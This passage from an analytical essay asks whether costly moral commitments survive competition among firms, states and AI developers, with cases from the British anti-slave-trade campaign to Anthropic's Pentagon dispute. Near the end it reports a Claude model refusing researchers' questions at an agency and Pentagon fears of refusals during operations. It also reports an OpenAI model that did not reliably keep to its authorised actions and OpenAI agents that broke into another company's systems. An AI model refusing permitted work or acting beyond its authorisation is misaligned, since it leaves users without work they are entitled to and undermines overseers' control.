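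If 10 per cent of ordinary firms reach the age of 40 and an ethical commitment halves that share, such a test would also need more than 400 firms of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would have to check whether each surviving firm still kept its commitment, because a firm whose owner had ended the spending but kept the name would otherwise count as a success.

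## States under rivalry for investment and for security

Governments compete for the factories that foreign companies build, and many also fear a neighbour's army. An investor can respond to a state's costly moral commitment by going elsewhere, and an enemy can exploit the commitment in a war. However, nobody can buy a state and cancel its moral spending, as a bidder can with a clothing company.

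### Competing for factories

In the usual model of a race to the bottom between governments, a company can build a factory in either of two countries. Suppose the factory would bring its host £10 million a year in wages and taxes, and each government values enforcing its ban on child labour at £3 million a year. The company picks the country with the weaker ban, or tosses a coin if the bans are equally strong. Each government can then expect the following yearly benefit.

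| | Other government enforces | Other government relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the ban | £8 million | £3 million |
| Relax the ban | £10 million | £5 million |

Whatever the other government does, relaxing the ban gains each government £5 million in expected investment and costs it only £3 million, so both relax and end up with £5 million instead of £8 million. A government that valued the ban at £6 million would keep it even after the other had relaxed its own.

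Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country tended to lower its labour standards when standards fell elsewhere. The published abstract doesn't give the size of this effect, but their earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), estimates it for 148 countries between 1985 and 2002. The draft uses an index of 37 kinds of violation of workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Higher scores mean better protection, and the average was 25.7.

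When the average score in other countries, weighted by the size of their economies, fell by one point, a country's own score fell by about 0.41 points. A fall of one standard deviation elsewhere lowered it by 3.8 per cent. Because governments also react to each other's reactions, a shock that would by itself lower every country's score by one point lowers it by about 1.7 points in total (1 + 0.41 + 0.41² + ...). Within a single year, governments therefore amplify each other's cuts but do not drive standards to zero. Low standards also carry over into later years, which would make the total effect larger, but the draft does not calculate by how much.

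Governments competed mostly through enforcement. They responded more consistently to changes in how far other countries respected workers' rights in practice than to changes in those countries' laws. Countries that had ratified two international conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices. Competition was strongest among countries with low standards, where a fall of one standard deviation in other countries' scores lowered a country's own score by 5.1 per cent. Among countries with higher standards, only enforcement changed, and by less than 1 per cent.

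The estimate depends heavily on how Davies and Vadlamannati account for worldwide changes. When they allowed for a steady trend over time, the response was 0.41. When they allowed instead for anything that affected all countries in a given year, it was −5.8, which would mean that countries raised their standards sharply when others cut theirs. They regard this as an artefact, because the average of "other countries" leaves out the country itself, so countries with high scores always face a slightly lower average than countries with low ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but a recession or better reporting of violations could still have lowered many scores at once without any government reacting to another. As evidence against this, Davies and Vadlamannati point out that groups of countries with similar trends responded very differently.

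The index also leaves out working conditions and child labour. Janz and Messerschmidt cite earlier warnings that collective rights are a poor stand-in for these, since globalisation might move the two in opposite directions. The study does not establish that investors prefer weak standards, and other research is divided on the question. Even if investors have no such preference, a race can start if politicians believe that they do.

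Theory does not settle the direction either. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren treat labour standards as a normal good, as Shleifer treats ethical conduct. In their model, joining the world economy makes a country richer, so its government chooses stricter standards than it would in isolation. But when more countries join, standards can fall or rise, depending on which countries compete with each other. So a government could lower its standards under competitive pressure and still have higher ones than if it had never opened to trade. In a 2021 draft, Im and McLaren reported that preliminary tests found no strong evidence of an effect in either direction.

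### When a large market raises standards

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described an opposite process, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose customers there, so they built cars that met the state's limits, and other states could then adopt the same rules at little cost.

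Whether a state's strict product rule changes what firms sell elsewhere depends on the size of that state's market. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 300,000 of them in a state that requires a cleaner engine costing £30 more. Putting that engine in the other 700,000 cars would cost £21 million. If designing and building two versions would add £25 million, the carmaker will sell the cleaner car everywhere. But if the strict state bought only 50,000 cars, putting the engine in the rest would cost £28.5 million, and the carmaker would build a dirtier version for everyone else. A carmaker that already meets the strict rule also has a reason to support it in other states, because it would raise costs for rivals that don't yet meet it.

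The effect is strongest for rules about the product itself. Inspectors can test a car's exhaust at the port, but they can't tell from a shirt whether a child sewed it. A government that wants to keep out shirts made by children needs reliable information from foreign workshops. Otherwise it can try to regulate what its own companies do abroad, as American law has done for bribery since 1977.

Labour standards seem to spread through trade to some extent. Davies and Vadlamannati cite a 2009 study by Greenhill and colleagues that found this effect between trading partners. A country may therefore face pressure to raise its standards from the countries that buy its exports, and to lower them from the countries that compete with it for factories.

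### Conquest and imitation

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of selection among states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He modelled states on firms in a market. No higher authority protects states, so each has to look after itself. States that ignore the balance of power, or defend themselves less effectively than others, lose territory, influence or independence. The rest copy the most successful, as European armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia defeated France in 1871. Waltz's account, like Alchian's, does not depend on anyone calculating well.

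On this account, a government that renounces an effective weapon for moral reasons may lose to an enemy (selection) or take the weapon up again because it fears defeat (adaptation).

Defeat eliminates few states. About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's book *State Death* (2007). That is a loss of a little under 0.4 per cent a year, compared with nearly 6 per cent for the ordinary Danish companies in the study by Thomsen and colleagues. If a scruple raised the yearly risk of disappearing by a fifth, then over a century the number of scrupulous firms would fall by about two-thirds relative to other firms, but the number of scrupulous states would fall by only about 7 per cent relative to other states.

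Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that conquest and occupation virtually stopped eliminating states after 1945. She also found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, and that location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would seize the buffer first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. A buffer state's own moral commitments would have little effect on this risk.

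Fazal's count covers recognised states, which have already survived the most dangerous period. Douglas Lemke has studied a wider group since 1810, including rebels and unrecognised governments that controlled territory. According to a note on his book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, defeat raises the risk of death, although conflict often strengthens states. The norm of respecting sovereignty after 1945 also seems, according to the note, to have lowered the death rate of such groups more than that of states.

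Scholars disagree about why conquest declined. Conquest should stay rare if it declined because territory matters less to a modern economy, but it could return if the decline depends on American power and a shared rule against taking land by force. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine tests that rule, and Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, argues that the future of the global order depends on the outcome there.

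Governments must decide how to defend themselves without waiting for good statistics. Even a small yearly risk of invasion may lead a state to change its policies, because invasion would be a catastrophe. Where few states cease to exist, most of the pressure on moral commitments comes from fear of invasion and from imitation.

### Whether decency helps in war

Some moral traits may make a state stronger. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815, a better record than other states. Their main explanations were that leaders who answer to voters avoid wars they are likely to lose, and that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative. Treating prisoners decently can also help, because enemy soldiers surrender more readily when they expect to be treated well.

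Michael Desch objected that many of these victories are weak evidence that democracy helps states win wars. In some, the winner was so much stronger that it would have won under any government. Others were won by alliances that included non-democracies. Britain and the United States count as winners of the Second World War, but the Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany. Alexander Downes later reanalysed the data, including draws and treating states that joined a war late as a separate group, and found that democracies were not significantly more likely to win.

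Choosing wars carefully also does little to help a state under attack, which does not choose its war. If decent treatment of prisoners shortens a war, the benefit offsets the burden, as when customers reward a firm for refusing child labour. A commitment that clearly weakens a state's economy or security and brings it nothing in return is a harder test.

### What the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain

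In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) describe Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, from 1807 to 1867, as the most expensive international moral action they could find in modern history. When the campaign began, British ships carried about half of all slaves crossing the Atlantic and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in British colonies. Britain also spent decades trying to stop other countries from trading slaves.

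About 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly sailors killed by disease off West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape estimate the economic cost at 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs duties no longer collected | 0.08 |
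| Trading in slaves and supplying the traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to Britain's Caribbean colonies | 0.54 |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for households in Britain | 0.24 |
| Stated total | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95, which is 0.17 more than the stated total. The difference equals the row for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape do not explain the difference, but British merchants exchanged many of these exports for slaves, so the row may overlap with supplies to slave traders.

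Naval, diplomatic and legal costs and compensation together came to only 0.14 per cent a year. The £20 million paid to slave owners was about 5 per cent of a year's output, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), but it is small when averaged over sixty years. Most of the cost was the trade Britain gave up and the higher price of sugar. These losses are harder to measure than government spending because they depend on how much Britain would have traded if it had continued the slave trade.

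Kaufmann and Pape argue that the policy had no hidden benefits that offset its costs. They report that historians now reject an older theory that West Indian slavery was already declining and that ending it suited British capitalism. The West African naval bases had almost no other use at the time. Many supporters also knew that they would lose by the policy. When 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, they said they expected to lose exports to Africa.

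The sugar colonies lost market share much as the share equation predicts. In the 35 years after 1807, British West Indian production fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. Their growth rates therefore differed by about four percentage points a year, enough to cut a market share from a half to a tenth in under 55 years. Britain's actual share of world sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent in 1850.

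The country as a whole fared much better. In 1867 Britain still had the world's largest navy and was its leading industrial power. A constant loss of 1.8 per cent of income does not compound as slower growth does. Even if the campaign had also slowed growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, Britain's economy would have ended up only about 6 per cent smaller after sixty years, a period in which an economy growing at 2 per cent a year more than triples. Britain could therefore give up most of an industry on moral grounds and keep its position among states.

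Britain did take risks with its security in its campaign against the slave trade. British searches of foreign ships led to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and to a long quarrel with France. Kaufmann and Pape argue that losing France as an ally pushed Britain towards Russia, which emboldened the tsar against the Ottoman Empire and so contributed to the Crimean War. Britain offended important military powers for a moral cause and let rivals grow richer at its expense, both of which a strict reading of theories like Waltz's would have ruled out.

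### Why British governments kept paying

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but few did anything about it. Those who eventually did were mainly Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for its sins. They also saw slave owners, aristocratic government and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system that oppressed them. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the Dissenters accepted such a high cost more because of their wish to reform Britain than out of concern for distant strangers.

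Dissenters were never close to a majority. Their leverage came from what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite measures. The abolitionists in Parliament, whom opponents mocked as "saints", had nothing to trade because they would not compromise on slavery and did not vote together on anything else. A party that wanted their support had to bear the cost of their cause and received only the popularity and legitimacy it brought.

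In 1807 Britain's ruling elite needed legitimacy after years of wartime repression, and abolishing the slave trade threatened its power less than widening the vote would have. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. Between 1835 and 1857, the gap between the two main parties was never more than 16 per cent of the vote, so either party could lose office by offending Dissenters. Competition for office therefore protected Britain's commitment to abolition, even though rivalry with other states made it expensive.

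Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan give more weight to conviction. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, they examined parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason members supported the patrols. Both accounts can be right, since Dissenters could elect members who shared their principles as well as frighten those who did not.

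The political protection had limits. British consumers paid about £5 million a year extra for sugar between 1835 and 1846, because import duties favoured sugar from British colonies. A government that tried to equalise the duties in 1841 fell from office when 33 of its own members deserted it. But in 1846 a mass campaign got the duties equalised, and Britons began to buy more sugar grown by slaves in Brazil and Cuba. Demand for slaves there rose, while the Royal Navy kept chasing slave ships.

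War and fear of revolution had also delayed the original ban. The House of Commons passed a bill to abolish the trade in 1792, but it stalled in the House of Lords. After the French king's execution and the outbreak of war with France in 1793, conservatives saw any reform as dangerous, and abolition bills failed repeatedly until 1805. Abolition succeeded only once the fear of revolution had receded and the victory at Trafalgar had made Britain safer, although Britain later continued its patrols through the Crimean War.

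### Flags, treaties and gunboats

For decades, Britain's campaign against the slave trade suffered from leakage, in which a forbidden activity shifts to people the rule does not bind. In peacetime, international law did not let one country's navy search another's merchant ships, so a slave trader could avoid British searches by sailing under a French, Spanish, Portuguese or American flag. By the late 1840s, other carriers had replaced almost all of the trade once carried by British ships, and West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, only slightly fewer than at the peak in the 1780s.

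Britain tried to close the gap with treaties. In 1817 it used threats, moral persuasion and cash payments to get Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands to accept mutual ship searches, according to Boston Review. The treaties also set up courts with judges from both countries to decide whether a captured ship was a slaver. These courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. But early treaties had loopholes, such as requiring that slaves be on board at the time of capture, and traders could still switch to the flag of a country that had not signed.

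Britain also used force. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, and within three years Portugal signed a stricter treaty. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil passed new laws against the trade, and by 1853 its imports of slaves had practically ended. The United States agreed to mutual searches in 1862, during its civil war, which removed the last flag that slave traders could usefully fly to avoid British searches. Cuba banned further imports in 1867.

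Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade. Patrols alone cannot explain this. Gwee and Tan find that the patrols captured some 1,600 ships but were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade, even when they took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet. The trade fell more when Brazil closed its market, partly because of British pressure. Boston Review gives the treaties more of the credit, since Brazil had for decades been party to an agreement condemning the trade and had become embarrassingly isolated. But Brazil had ignored that agreement until British ships arrived in its harbours.

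A weaker country could not have copied this strategy. Portugal and Brazil had no navy able to resist Britain's, but France and the United States did, and Britain backed down from confronting either. Kaufmann and Pape chose the campaign because it is an extreme case, and they regard it as the only one of its kind that clearly qualifies. It shows that a leading power can survive a costly moral commitment, but the lack of similar cases suggests that states seldom attempt one.

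### Leaving the mine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them and can kill civilians decades after a war. More than 160 countries joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended leaving, and in April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

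The governments said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made their region far more dangerous. Russia had used mines heavily in Ukraine, while its neighbours had given them up. Mines slow an advancing army, which matters to a small country waiting for its allies. The ministers wanted their forces to be free to choose any effective weapon, but promised to keep following the laws of war and to protect civilians.

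A government can make this decision without changing its values. The cost of giving up a weapon is roughly the chance of an attack multiplied by the extra damage the country would suffer without the weapon. Suppose mines would prevent £10 billion of damage in an invasion, and a government will accept an expected loss of £50 million a year to avoid using them. If it puts the chance of invasion at 0.2 per cent a year, the expected loss is £20 million and it stays in the treaty. If it raises that estimate to 2 per cent, the expected loss is £200 million and it leaves. A promise made in a peaceful decade may therefore be poor evidence of what a government will do under threat.

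The International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigners against mines disputed this calculation, saying that mines have limited value in modern warfare and that most of their victims are civilians. They also warned that a rule for wartime does little good if governments abandon it when war seems likely, and that each withdrawal makes the next one easier. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, so bordering Russia was not enough by itself to make a government leave. But Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's, and its government may judge the danger differently.

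The decision in the example depends heavily on the military value of mines, which is disputed. If mines would prevent only £1 billion of damage, the expected loss at a 2 per cent risk is £20 million, and the government would keep its promise. Nobody can measure in advance how much damage mines would prevent, and an anxious government has reason to assume a high figure. These five countries gave up the commitment after watching what happened to Ukraine, although no enemy had defeated any of them for lack of mines.

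### Cutting aid to pay for defence

In February 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid to poorer countries would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. The savings would help raise defence spending to 2.5 per cent of national output. He said he took no pleasure in the cut, but that Russia's war in Ukraine had brought a new era in which Europe had to do more for its own security.

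Anneliese Dodds, the minister for international development, resigned in protest at the aid cuts. She supported higher defence spending but objected to funding it entirely from the aid budget. She warned that the cuts would take food and healthcare from desperate people and damage Britain's reputation while Russia was expanding its influence abroad. She saw aid as partly a security policy, so some of the saving would be a false economy.

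The aid cut was worth about 0.2 per cent of national income a year, roughly a ninth of what Kaufmann and Pape estimate the campaign against the slave trade cost. It was also less than half of 1 per cent of all public spending, so the government could have found the money elsewhere or raised taxes. Britain had already cut aid from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic. The military threat explains why the government wanted more money for defence, but not why it took the money from aid.

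Domestic politics probably explains much of that choice. The people who lose most from an aid cut live abroad and cannot vote in Britain, and neither could the people on the slave ships. But in the 1840s a fifth of British voters were Dissenters, whose support could decide who governed. In 2025 supporters of aid had no comparable influence over either main party.

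## AI developers that accept a cost for restraint

Companies that develop advanced AI compete for customers and are part of a contest between states. Several have promised limits on what they will build, release or sell. The record covers only a few companies over two years, which is too little to establish how often such promises last, but it does show what happens when keeping one puts a company at a disadvantage.

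### Promises loosened with rivals in view

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone programme, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it.

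Two months later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. Under the revision, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the overall danger and that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm. It promised to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

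Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

All three are cases of adaptation, and none of the companies was close to failing. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could easily have afforded to keep refusing weapons work. The companies had little room for restraint only if they needed to stay near the front of the field. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that is three months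 ahead and pauses for five months to work on safeguards ends up two months behind, however profitable it is.

OpenAI's clause resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's result in which every supplier converges on the conduct of the least scrupulous. If every developer adopted the clause and followed it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, but one careless newcomer would free all the others to lower theirs. Anthropic's condition for pausing can fail more easily, because it fails if a rival is close behind, even a careful one.

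Supporters say voluntary policies let companies try out practices that a law could later require, and that this can work even if companies are free to revise the policies. Critics reply that the policies produce information about danger but don't stop anyone from training the next model. Each company also stood to make money from loosening its policy, so its stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives.

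### Two uses that Anthropic refused

In the same month it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the American military's use of Claude.

Anthropic was willing to do military work. In June 2024, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, it described itself as the first AI company to deploy frontier models, the most advanced kind, on classified government networks. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

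That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but objected to autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. The company could therefore drop its objection to autonomous weapons once models improved, without changing its values.

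On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also wrote on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to S&P Global, a government lawyer conceded in court a month later that the post had no legal effect.

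Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

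In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)) by a vote of two to one.

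Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The law Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one the D.C. Circuit considered covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq explains. The appeals court majority held that a supplier could be a risk without a hostile motive. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

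Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

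### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Military commanders, unlike a software company, answer to elected officials. A manufacturer has no say over a missile after selling it, but an AI model can refuse an instruction during an operation.

Pentagon officials feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, and they had some evidence that it might. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that one of its potential operations would break Claude's terms of use. The war with Iran began within days of the dispute, which made the concern less hypothetical.

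In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that weapons developers make up the department's supply chain, so a model they cannot use to develop weapons is a risk to that supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic also forbade battlefield management, a much broader restriction than the two limits Anthropic describes. The negotiating documents would show which account is right, but the two sides have not published them in full.

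These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else, but are less convincing as a reason to stop other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. At the March hearing, the government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. The law firm asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now count as a supply-chain risk too.

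"Lawful" uses also include some that the law has not yet addressed, and Anthropic's refusal mattered most for these. American agencies can buy some personal data, such as location records, that they might need a warrant to demand. AI could combine these purchases into a detailed picture of millions of people before any legislature had considered whether to allow it.

### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was the smallest part of what Anthropic could lose. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's moral commitment can only take its own business elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also restrict what its contractors bought.

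Anthropic's finance chief estimated in March that the designation could reduce 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. Anthropic later said it had lost billions in business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own figure, not damages set by a court. Anthropic had reason to choose a high estimate because it was asking a judge for urgent relief.

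Anthropic's run-rate revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to over $47 billion in May.

| Loss in one year | Share of February run rate | Share of May run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (the whole contract) | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| $5 billion | 36% | 11% |

The top row probably overstates the direct loss, because $200 million was a maximum and might have been spread over several years. Government contracts brought in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's total revenue, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The bottom row assumes that many private customers would also leave.

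Such an exodus would have been more likely if Hegseth's original ban had been enforceable. Under the law that the D.C. Circuit considered, a contractor has to remove Claude from its Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing, and it can usually keep using Claude elsewhere. Some contractors may still avoid Claude altogether, because they would otherwise have to document which employees use it for what.

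Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the months after the refusal, but the refusal may not have caused that growth and may even have reduced it. If the company's run rate would have reached $50 billion in May without the dispute, the refusal cost it $3 billion a year in revenue, and the company still reported growth of 236 per cent. Measuring the effect would require knowing how an otherwise identical company would have fared if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

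Anthropic's growth sped up after the dispute began. In February the company said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, a pace that would have produced only about $25 billion by May. The publicity may have helped, since Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude, but it would take nearly 14 million new subscribers paying $20 a month to account for even a tenth of the $33 billion increase. Better models and business demand for coding tools are more likely to explain most of the growth.

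The refusal could still have been sincere even if it attracted more revenue than it lost, because nobody at Anthropic could have known in February how customers would react.

In June of that year, the Commerce Department also imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The prospectus lists both the restrictions and the Pentagon dispute as government actions that hurt Anthropic's business, but listing them together does not show that one led to the other. A company that offends a government whose permission it needs to export risks losing more than its sales to that government.

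Anthropic had unusual financial slack. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting revaluation caused by the company's rising share price. A firm that sold 60 per cent of its drone software to the Pentagon could not have refused so safely. Anthropic's survival is therefore weak evidence that smaller defence suppliers could survive acting on the same scruple.

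### Who took its place

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is a form of selection, carried out by a single customer, and other suppliers gained the business.

By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Some of this work would have been hard to reconcile with the weapons promise Google had dropped a year earlier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was preparing to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October. The Pentagon had reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war, so replacing the supplier took months.

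The armed forces' continued access to advanced AI supports the replacement excuse less than it first seems to, because the rivals that replaced Anthropic may not have agreed to everything it refused. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits bind, OpenAI won the business while keeping much the same restrictions as Anthropic.

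The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms but objected to Anthropic's. One possible explanation is that the disagreement was mainly about who decides what counts as a forbidden use. OpenAI says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". A limit that follows the government's own reading of the law barely restricts the government, and it protects less if that reading changes. Another possibility is that relations with Anthropic had become too hostile for either side to accept wording it would have accepted from someone else.

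OpenAI's contract also does not control what the other suppliers allow. With eight companies available, one willing to support an autonomous weapon may be enough. Anthropic's refusal may still have delayed such a use or made rivals write down limits they would otherwise have left vague. Outsiders could judge this better if they could compare the contracts clause by clause.

### Models held back

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. No agreement with other developers required OpenAI to hold it back, and the company gave up whatever the model would have earned.

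A company with no scruples might also have withheld the model. Businesses do not want an AI agent that takes actions they never approved, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems that summer. Suppose a release would bring in $1 billion of extra profit but carried a 5 per cent chance of an accident costing OpenAI $30 billion. The expected loss would be $1.5 billion, so withholding the model would be more profitable. OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. On this reading, restraint offsets its own cost by attracting customers and reducing the risk of lawsuits, so a developer has no competitive reason to abandon it.

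Anthropic accepted a longer delay when it held back Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws in software, from February to June 2026. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. A four-month delay can use up a whole lead when rivals are only a few months behind. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic's reputation would also have suffered if criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks.

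On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security and related projects.

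If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay equals half of Anthropic's lead. The delay may also set Anthropic back further than it would have a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week halt to all progress would lose as much as a twelve-week halt would have in 2025. Anthropic's halt was much narrower, however, because it could keep refining and selling existing models.

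Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It had released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks before the announcement. Its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Those files are among the company's most valuable assets, so even a purely selfish owner would spend money guarding them against theft.

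Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. But the stock was joining a major set of share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it whatever they thought of the delay. The rise therefore cannot show whether investors considered the delay cheap, profitable or unimportant.

Shareholders may have little power to reverse such decisions. Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share, which protects the company from the kind of takeover that can end a clothing firm's ethical spending. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. In it, Anthropic told investors that slowing development required the whole industry to act, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. This forecast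 implies that Anthropic would lose its position if it held back alone for long.

### Whether rivals copy restraint

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but argues that a company can also start a "race to the top" by making safety something developers compete on.

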